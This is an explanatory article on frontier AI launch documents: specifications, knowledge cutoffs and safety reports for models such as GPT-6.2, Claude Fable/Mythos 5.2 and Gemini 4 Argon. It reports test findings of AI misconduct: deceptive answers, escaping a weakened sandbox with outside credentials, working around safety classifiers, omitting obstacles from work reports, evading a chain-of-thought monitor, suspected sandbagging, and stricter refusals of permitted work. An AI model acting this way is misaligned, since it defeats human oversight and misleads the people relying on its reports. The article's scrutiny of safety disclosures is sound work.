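# What AI developers publish when they release a frontier model: safety evaluations, knowledge cutoffs and other launch disclosures

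## What developers publish when they launch a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws define the category by the amount of computation used in training, while companies use their own judgement. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offer them in their own apps, such as ChatGPT, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies connect their software to a model and pay by use. A bank's chat window may therefore run on a model that the bank did not build and cannot inspect. The bank's programmers, and anyone else who wants to judge the model, depend largely on what the developer publishes at launch.

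OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 followed the usual pattern. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is partly a sales document, with sections on professional work, computer use, safety and pricing. On the same day, the company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a long report on safety tests. Programmers can look up what the model accepts, what it costs and how recent its knowledge is in the developer documentation.

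### The specification

Two examples show the usual fields. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*. The retirement dates come from the *GPT-6 Astra* page on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
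| Context window | 1,050,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Maximum output | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Input; output | text and images; text | text and images; text |
| Stated knowledge cutoff | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Price per million tokens, input; output | $10; $50 | $8; $40 |
| Retirement not before | 8 September 2027 (on Amazon's service) | 9 November 2027 |

Models read and write text in tokens, which are sometimes whole words and often parts of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, from text or other input, that a model can take into account at once. The model's reply must also fit in the window. For example, GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens is the sum of its maximum input of 922,000 and its maximum output of 128,000.

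The amount of text that fits in a context window depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, a million tokens came to about 750,000 words on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only about 555,000, about a quarter fewer, on Claude Opus 4.7, which has a newer tokenizer. The size of the window can also vary by host. Anthropic's top Opus model at that time had a window of a million tokens on the company's own API and 200,000 on Microsoft's cloud service.

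A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video. Neither model in the table accepts audio, so a programmer who wants to summarize a recorded phone call must first transcribe it with another tool.

Developers charge separately for input and output tokens. If a programmer sends GPT-6 Astra a report of 20,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 2,000, the input costs 20 cents and the output costs 10 cents. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by half for the whole request, so a prompt of 300,000 tokens costs $6 instead of $3 at the base rate. The cost also depends on the tokenizer, because a text split into a third more tokens costs a third more to send at the same listed price.

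The stated knowledge cutoff is the date the developer gives as the end of the model's training data or of its reliable knowledge. A model learns from a fixed collection of data, and its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) do not change after training ends, so they contain no information about events after the data was collected. Developers then spend some months on further work and testing before launch. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge was already more than four months old when Amazon began offering the model on 8 September 2026.

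Anthropic distinguishes a training data cutoff, which marks the full range of the data, from a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so any collection of text has relatively little about its own last months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page gives a single date without defining it. Neither kind of date reliably shows where a model's knowledge ends, because the effective cutoff, the point after which its measured knowledge drops, can differ by source and subject.

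A model's knowledge cutoff still matters when the model can search the web. During a search, software fetches pages and places their text in the context window, where the model can use it for the current task. The weights do not change, so a new conversation starts from the old knowledge. Search is also optional. OpenAI lists it among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, and Anthropic notes that a customer's administrator can disable it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that ChatGPT browses by default but many API queries do not, so the company measured factual errors with browsing on and off. Even when search is available, the model has to identify which questions need it. A programmer who asks for code that uses a software library may get code for the version that was current during training, with no sign that anything has changed since.

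The retirement date is the day the developer stops serving the model. In May 2026 Anthropic was warning customers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, after which software that still called them would fail. Both models' identifiers carry a date in May 2025. Until a model is retired, its identifier usually points to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. This is convenient for programmers, and it also matters for safety because test results describe a particular version. Without a fixed identifier, nobody outside the company could tell whether the version on sale is the one that was tested.

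### What the safety tests measure

A safety report is any published document with safety results for a named model, whatever the developer calls the document. Most of the tests are refusal and misuse tests, dangerous-capability evaluations, or tests of the model's own conduct. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, is old for this field but has clear examples of these tests.

In refusal and misuse tests, the developer gives the model forbidden requests and counts the unsafe replies. OpenAI asked GPT-5 for hateful content, illicit advice and other forbidden material, and had another language model judge whether each reply broke the company's policy. It also tried known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, the GPT-5 reasoning model scored 0.995, where 1 would mean no unsafe replies, and the faster GPT-5 model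 scored 0.934, or roughly one unsafe reply in fifteen. Because OpenAI already knew these jailbreaks, even the higher score is weak evidence of how the model would handle one invented after launch. OpenAI's recent models did so well on its standard set of forbidden requests that the company no longer found the results informative, and it built a harder set modelled on real conversations.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. Testers measure what the model is able to do even if it would normally refuse, since a jailbreak may remove the refusal. The GPT-6.2 card covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the model's capacity to advance AI development. The results are hard to interpret because nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model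 could help cause such harm. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model reached that threshold, but treated the model as High as a precaution.

Tests of conduct examine how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. They cover traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them, and deception, which OpenAI defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. To measure deception, OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 answered deceptively 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning model. When testers broke the models' browsing tools, the rates were 61 per cent for o3 and 11 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning model.

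These large improvements may partly reflect practice at this sort of test, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images and broken tools and rewarded it for admitting failure. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions from other researchers, where the measure of how often the model rightly declined to answer rose from 0.44 to 0.53.

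### From test results to a release decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Broadly, the developer tests the model, decides which threshold it has reached in each area of risk, adds the safeguards required at that level, and judges whether they are enough.

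In the system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models from earlier in 2026, OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement. It then fitted safeguards to each model and concluded that they sufficiently reduced the risk. A developer may still release a model that reaches Critical, the level above High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the GPT-6.2 system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI released them with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. The threshold therefore indicates how much protection the developer thinks it must provide, while the release decision depends on whether that protection is adequate, a judgement that no single test score can settle.

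OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes when the company makes this judgement. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research in isolated environments to use by the company's own staff, and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct, which capability thresholds don't measure. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users accurately what work it had done.

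### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

Today's safety reports descend from the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, formally published in 2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a card describing its intended uses, test results and limits. They wanted developers, buyers and policymakers to compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, so they asked for results broken down by group, which would show whether a model worked worse for some people than for others. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections: basic facts about the model, its intended uses, factors that may affect how well it works, performance measures, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice for users.

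All this was meant to fit on a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the proposal's own examples, which were cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each model has a single task, so its maker can state the intended use in a sentence and measure most of what matters by counting errors.

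A large language model has no single task, and its behavior depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it. A system card is a launch report that accounts for this by covering the model together with its safeguards and product setting. It usually includes safety evaluations. Developers began to publish system cards for large language models in about 2023, when OpenAI issued one for GPT-4. The word "system" fits GPT-5 because in ChatGPT it consists of several models and a router, which decides which of them should answer. A technical report, by contrast, mainly describes how the developer built the model and how it performs on benchmarks. It may include a chapter on safety or omit the subject entirely.

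Companies use these names loosely. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a "model card" for an image classifier alongside "system cards" and "addenda" to earlier ones. Amazon files its GPT-6 Astra page under "model card", although the page is a specification sheet that refers readers to OpenAI's safety site. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model. They say no authoritative standard fixes what a developer must include or in how much detail. A technical report may therefore contain many safety results and a model card none.

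Mitchell and colleagues recognized from the outset that the accuracy of a card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. A published result is good evidence that the developer ran a test, but weaker evidence that the test was demanding or that it covers the product a customer will use. OpenAI, for example, did not rerun its safety evaluations for GPT-5's "pro" setting, which spends more computation on each answer, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting strong proxies.

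A missing safety report is even harder to interpret. The developer may have run no tests, may have kept the results private, may have put them in a document with an unexpected name, or may be a few weeks late in publishing them.

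## What current launch documents contain

Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released new top models. Their specifications are short and easy to compare, but their safety reports are much longer and differ so much in layout and choice of tests that a result in one often has no counterpart in another.

### The specifications side by side

Most of the figures below come from TecAdmin (2026), which took them from the developers' announcements, model pages and price lists. The cutoff for Gemini 4 Argon is in Google's model card, which Mowshowitz summarizes in a review. Where a developer gives only a month, the count in the last column starts at the end of that month.

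| Model | Released in 2026 | Context window (tokens) | Maximum output (tokens) | Price per million tokens, input; output | Stated cutoff | Months from cutoff to release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $8; $40 | 18 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $2; $10 | 1 June 2026 | 5.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $8; $40 | June 2026 | 4.3 |
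| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 1,000,000 | about 64,000 by default | $2; $10 until 30 November, then $4; $20 | March 2026 | 6.4 |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | 1,000,000 | not listed | $1.50; $4.50 | not listed | – |

Anthropic also gives the limits and cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 in its *Models overview*, and the price in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). TecAdmin gives no cutoff for Qwen4-Max or for the three Gemini 4 models that Google released in November.

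A higher version number doesn't guarantee newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier model. Fable 5.1's knowledge was therefore about two months old at launch, while Fable 5.2's was more than four months old. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra but moved the stated cutoff by only 18 days. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a cutoff two weeks later than Astra's so, going by these dates, it is the better choice for a question about late May 2026. These comparisons assume that the dates are accurate and that developers mean the same thing by them. Google warns that Argon's knowledge may be less up to date in some domains.

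### One specification, field by field

The entry for Claude Fable 5.2 lists the model's identifier as claude-fable-5-2. Unlike the older identifier claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, it doesn't include a date, so programmers can no longer tell from the name alone when Anthropic fixed the version behind it.

Users who request Fable may also get a reply from another model. Fable's safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. When they do, Anthropic serves a reply from Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Google planned to start sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin.

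Anthropic charges the standard rate across Fable 5.2's whole context window. A 300,000-token prompt costs $2.40, without the surcharge that OpenAI adds to long prompts on GPT-6 Astra. Reusing text that Anthropic's servers have already processed costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Batch jobs cost half the normal rate. An optional fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

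Fable 5.2 reasons before it answers, at "high" effort by default, and customers can't turn the reasoning off. It rejects any request that forces it to use a tool. Anthropic also tells programmers to leave out three common settings that control how random a model's output is. Software written for an older Claude model may therefore fail on Fable 5.2, even though the context window is large enough and the price is lower.

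### Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Fable and Mythos are two configurations of the same model weights. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only customers Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Their September 2026 card is about 210 pages long. The table shows how Anthropic divided those pages into chapters and the main result it reported in each.

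| Chapter | Pages | Anthropic's main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks under the Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | The model reaches the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | The strongest overall capabilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias | 18 | Somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than recent Claude models gave |
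| Safety of agents | 13 | The company's best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection |
| Alignment | 49 | Slightly more misaligned behavior than Claude Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 |
| Model welfare | 27 | Broadly similar to earlier models |
| General capabilities | 40 | Better than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most tests |

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The welfare chapter covers the model's expressed attitudes to its own circumstances, which have little direct bearing on whether it is safe to use.

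Unless otherwise noted, the results in the card come from the model's final snapshots. Anthropic tests Mythos to see what the model can do and Fable to see what public users will encounter, and it labels each result with the version tested. It also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and it gives outside testers different iterations of the model.

The labels matter because a refusal by Fable may come from a safeguard that Mythos lacks. They are not always clear. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the executive summary as having more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but describes Mythos in the introduction as having no safeguards. Labels can also be wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort setting behind one benchmark result.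 It listed these changes in a changelog at the front of the card.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met its CB-1 threshold, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, where a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported consistent findings.

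Another threshold decision shows how much discretion developers have. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but the second would apply equally to a reassuring score. OpenAI did the opposite in biology when it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence.

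Anthropic also disclosed what had got worse in Mythos 5.1. Compared with Opus 5, it more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Under pressure it was less honest than recent Claude models, and it more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood nearly harmless. Without access to sources, it declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

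The card reports incidents as well as scores. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a model, to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. While monitoring internal use, the company also found the model working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the replies it checked. Separately, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about model behavior in cybersecurity tests, so the scores in this card do not fully explain the new rating.

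The section numbers cited in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Anthropic kept the same chapter order in its November card, which makes it easier to follow one test from release to release. In one such test, the company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

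The improvement is hard to interpret because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also the recent Claude models that most often expressed suspicion that they were being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. Suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because Claude Opus 5.5 expressed it less often and used outside material in only 3.3 per cent of the scenarios.

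For the same launch, Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 software flaws that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3 per cent. Anthropic reports this as a 10.2 per cent improvement, which is correct as a relative increase, but the difference is 8.3 percentage points. If some of the flaws became public before June 2026, the models may have read about them in training.

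### OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2

OpenAI publishes its safety reports on its Deployment Safety Hub website, where each report is a set of linked pages with a PDF copy. The GPT-6.2 report opens with a change log and a safety overview. It then covers training data, the company's internal use of the models, the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and the safeguards.

OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity and its High threshold in biology and chemistry. Unlike Sol, Astra also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released to customers to do so. Before staff used Astra more widely, OpenAI set up Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

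The self-improvement decision drew on five tests, which Mowshowitz describes. In the first stage, the model must work out from code and logs why an experiment at OpenAI failed, and write a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version does. In the second stage, it must cut the time needed to train a small language model and improve an existing one within a fixed budget. It must also build machine-learning models from competition data, which OpenAI ranks against reference solutions. Mowshowitz saw a huge jump on the training-speed test. He thought the five tests were incomplete by themselves but good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

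In cybersecurity, OpenAI tested the models on flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 50.5 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If the stated cutoffs are right, neither GPT-6.2 model could have learned about these flaws in training, so the test measures skill rather than memory.

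Other evidence in the card is less clear. The security firm Irregular found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that gave a malicious app access to private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and Mowshowitz reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The threshold doesn't show how much the model improved, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level.

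The biology results conflict too. On OpenAI's own tests, scores fell slightly at the High level and rose slightly at the Critical level. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains in some places and losses in others. Two experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized the tests and held back, a behavior known as sandbagging. This is possible, but different tests can also produce different results without sandbagging, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

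OpenAI put the main regressions in the overview. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks in early tests, so OpenAI made them refuse more requests. Infobae reports that the stricter refusals make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI permits. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

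The finding about obstacles also shows that a developer can only report a regression that it has a test for. The GPT-6.2 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, both have a section headed "Blocker Deception". The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month before the update, includes sections on deception about code and about a broken search tool, but none with that name.

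Most of the overview compares GPT-6.2 with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so interpreting it requires knowing how well Astra behaved. OpenAI reports that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI said that Astra had drawn roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Matching Astra therefore means keeping that improvement. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He expects test results to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks equal scores mean the company is losing ground.

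### The conditions of a test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the company's testing methods in unusual detail. For requests that break its content rules, OpenAI tests the model without the surrounding safeguards, such as the classifiers that scan conversations and block unsafe replies. The scores should therefore understate the finished product's safety, at least where those safeguards work. They also come from OpenAI's harder set of test conversations, which the company built around cases that its existing models had handled badly.

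On that set, the share of acceptable replies to requests for gore fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.585 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. These scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way.

To estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI had it write a new final reply to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations, then used software to label the replies. The company predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. When OpenAI ran the simulation on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates typically differed from the actual ones by a factor of 1.2. It could not fairly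 check the forecasts in its previous card because it had since changed the method.

The amount of reasoning a model does can also change its results. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which it said reflected the vast majority of use, and capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. The safety scores therefore don't show how the model responds to harmful requests at the highest setting, where it is most capable.

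Comparing scores between cards also requires care. OpenAI reruns its tests on recent snapshots of older models, so the score for GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 card may differ from the one published at GPT-5.5's launch. OpenAI also changes its policies, test questions and automatic graders over time, and advises readers not to compare scores from different tables directly.

One name may also cover several models. A week after launching GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI released a third version, called simply GPT-6.2, for ordinary conversations in ChatGPT. According to *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, from the Polish technology site Geekweek, OpenAI dates this version 23 November and places it at the same three thresholds as Astra. It refused slightly more legitimate requests in difficult tests. Someone who looks up "GPT-6.2" needs to know which of the three models they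 are using to tell which scores apply.

OpenAI handles many of these variants with short updates. Its hub lists two for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the company issued the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a separate card. The addendum has its own sections on images, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment. An addendum may therefore contain a good deal of new evidence, although readers still need the original card to understand the whole.

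### Google's two documents for Gemini 4 Argon

Google describes Argon in two documents, a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. The card covers the kinds of training data, the hardware, where customers can use the model, benchmark scores, intended uses and the knowledge cutoff. Its safety section is brief. Google states that the results of its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz did not find that wording reassuring.

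The long report describes Google's safeguards and the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds. One concerns serious help with cyber attacks, another concerns serious help with biological weapons, and the third concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's potential to undermine or evade human oversight.

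Google's "cannot rule out approaching" is a weaker claim than OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 met a threshold. But the two companies define their thresholds differently, so the wording alone doesn't show that Argon is less dangerous than GPT-6.2. Google responded much as OpenAI did, by adding safeguards before release.

The report also has three new assessments: how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind, how likely the models are to escape human control, and how they tend to behave. Google says it expanded its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and the risks warrant more openness. Mowshowitz approved of the format, a compact card accompanied by a very long report.

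He was less happy with the contents. He often found scores with no way to tell what they meant, and he called the layout of the threshold table sloppy and confusing. His most serious complaint was selective comparison. Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and he thought it chose the measures so that Argon always won. He gave sycophancy as the clearest example.

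Google says that Argon significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests, with details in a later chapter of the report. If that chapter covers the same measures, the changing baseline would be more a presentation flaw than a way to hide bad results. But readers shouldn't have to assemble the comparison from separate chapters, and Google does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. Google is also vague about how its safeguards work, which Mowshowitz attributes to trade secrets. Disclosing the details of a filter could help attackers as well as competitors, but without them outsiders have to trust that the filter is strong.

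### Whether the tests cover every modality

Text-only tests miss harmful requests in which the text looks innocent and an image supplies the dangerous part. OpenAI tests for such requests, but less thoroughly than it tests text. Its GPT-5.6 card reports a test of combined text and images with four categories: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.975 and 0.999 on them. The text test has eight categories, including violent and non-violent crime, which the image test lacks. If a user uploaded a photograph of a half-built device and asked what to do next, the request would fall outside all four image categories. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use also excluded conversations that mixed text with other media.

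Later cards still have a section on images, but it is short. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, it is at most about a page long, while the chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is 28 pages. Geekweek reports that the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6 Sol on harmful combinations of text and image, except on extremism, where it did slightly worse.

The contents list of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has no section on harmful images, and its four multimodal benchmarks are in the capabilities chapter. Some of the safety tests probably involve images, because the card includes tests of malicious computer use and of prompt injection during computer use, and agents that operate a computer usually work from screenshots. A reader who wants to know how Fable handles a harmful photograph would still have to search the individual tests.

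The Gemini 4 models accept text, images, audio and video, which makes them much harder to test fully. These four kinds of input can occur alone or together in 15 combinations, and testing each kind separately covers only four. Google reports that Argon is better at resisting prompt injections from all sources. "All sources" could include instructions spoken in a recording or shown in a video, but the phrase doesn't establish that Google tested them.

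Models that produce media other than text often have their own documents. OpenAI's hub has a separate card for ChatGPT Images 2.6 that covers safety tests, safeguards and ways to trace where an image came from. Separate cards keep each document manageable, but someone who uses a text model and an image generator in the same conversation has to read two cards, and both may omit the risks of using the models together.

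### Why page count is a poor measure

Readers often treat a long card as a sign of a careful developer, with some justification, since nobody can check a test that the developer doesn't describe, and descriptions take space. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's shorter card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7.

How much a company appears to disclose depends heavily on how it divides the material among documents. Google appears the least forthcoming of the three developers if one counts only Argon's model card, but the most forthcoming if one includes the safety report. OpenAI spreads its evidence over cards, updates and addenda, so the length of any one document is a poor measure of how much the company has disclosed. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, general capabilities and model welfare take up 67 pages, nearly a third of the total, and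 the appendix lists the websites that Anthropic blocked during one benchmark.

A better measure of disclosure is whether readers can tell what a result means. Anthropic published the number of scenarios in its sandbox test and the scores of four other models. It also disclosed that the sandbox was deliberately weak and gave the models' suspicion of being tested as a reason for doubt. All this fits in a paragraph. Google states in its model card that Argon's red-teaming results met the company's launch thresholds, but readers who don't know the thresholds can't tell whether that was difficult.

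## Testing the stated knowledge cutoff and context limit

Outsiders cannot repeat many of the tests in a safety report, because they lack the private test questions and the versions of the model without safeguards. The knowledge cutoff and context window are easier to check. Anyone with access to a model can ask it about dated events or send it a very long document, then compare the results with the developer's stated figures. Researchers who tested cutoffs this way found that some stated dates were accurate to within weeks, while others were many months later than the point where the model's knowledge dropped.

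### What a cutoff date can mean

A researcher who wants to know whether a model could have read a particular web page needs Anthropic's training data cutoff, while someone asking about a change in the tax rules needs Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff. People also use "cutoff" for the date a model gives when asked.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a reliable knowledge cutoff and a training data cutoff for each of ten models. The gap between the two dates ranged from zero to six months.

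| Claude model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 0 |

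The last row is surprising because a collection usually contains little text from its last months. Anthropic may have added a lot of recent text for these two models, or it may have applied a looser standard for the reliable date. Its documentation gives no measurable criterion for that date.

Anthropic's own pages are also inconsistent about which date is the reliable knowledge cutoff and which is the end of the training data. In July 2025 Anthropic described Sonnet 4's knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to March 2025, the month that its later documentation gives for the end of the training data. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, which is the reliable date in the table above, and July 2025 for Haiku 4.5, which is the training date. Someone relying on the help page would think the two models' knowledge ended a month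 apart, but the developer documentation puts them six months apart by either definition.

In September 2025 Anthropic listed only the training date for most models. It added the reliable date later that year, but by October 2026 it was back to listing one date per model and referring readers to a separate page for both. OpenAI and Google also publish a single date. OpenAI gives its date to the day, but this adds little because OpenAI doesn't define what the date means.

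Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the knowledge cutoff as May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document for the European market, states that the company collected some of the training data as late as July 2026, the month of the launch. These dates can both be correct, because the July data may consist of example prompts, human ratings of replies, or text written by other models, all of which can shape a model's behavior without teaching it much about recent events. However, Anthropic also gives July 2026 as the end of the period in which its crawler collected web pages, so the later data may include ordinary web text.

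The summary isn't detailed enough to settle this. Reviewers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Their review, *Claude Opus 5*, says the only individual dataset Anthropic describes is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl is also a main reason a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff.

### Old text in new training data

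Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether a model's knowledge of a source ends at the developer's stated cutoff. They used sources that exist in many dated versions and checked which version each model predicted best.

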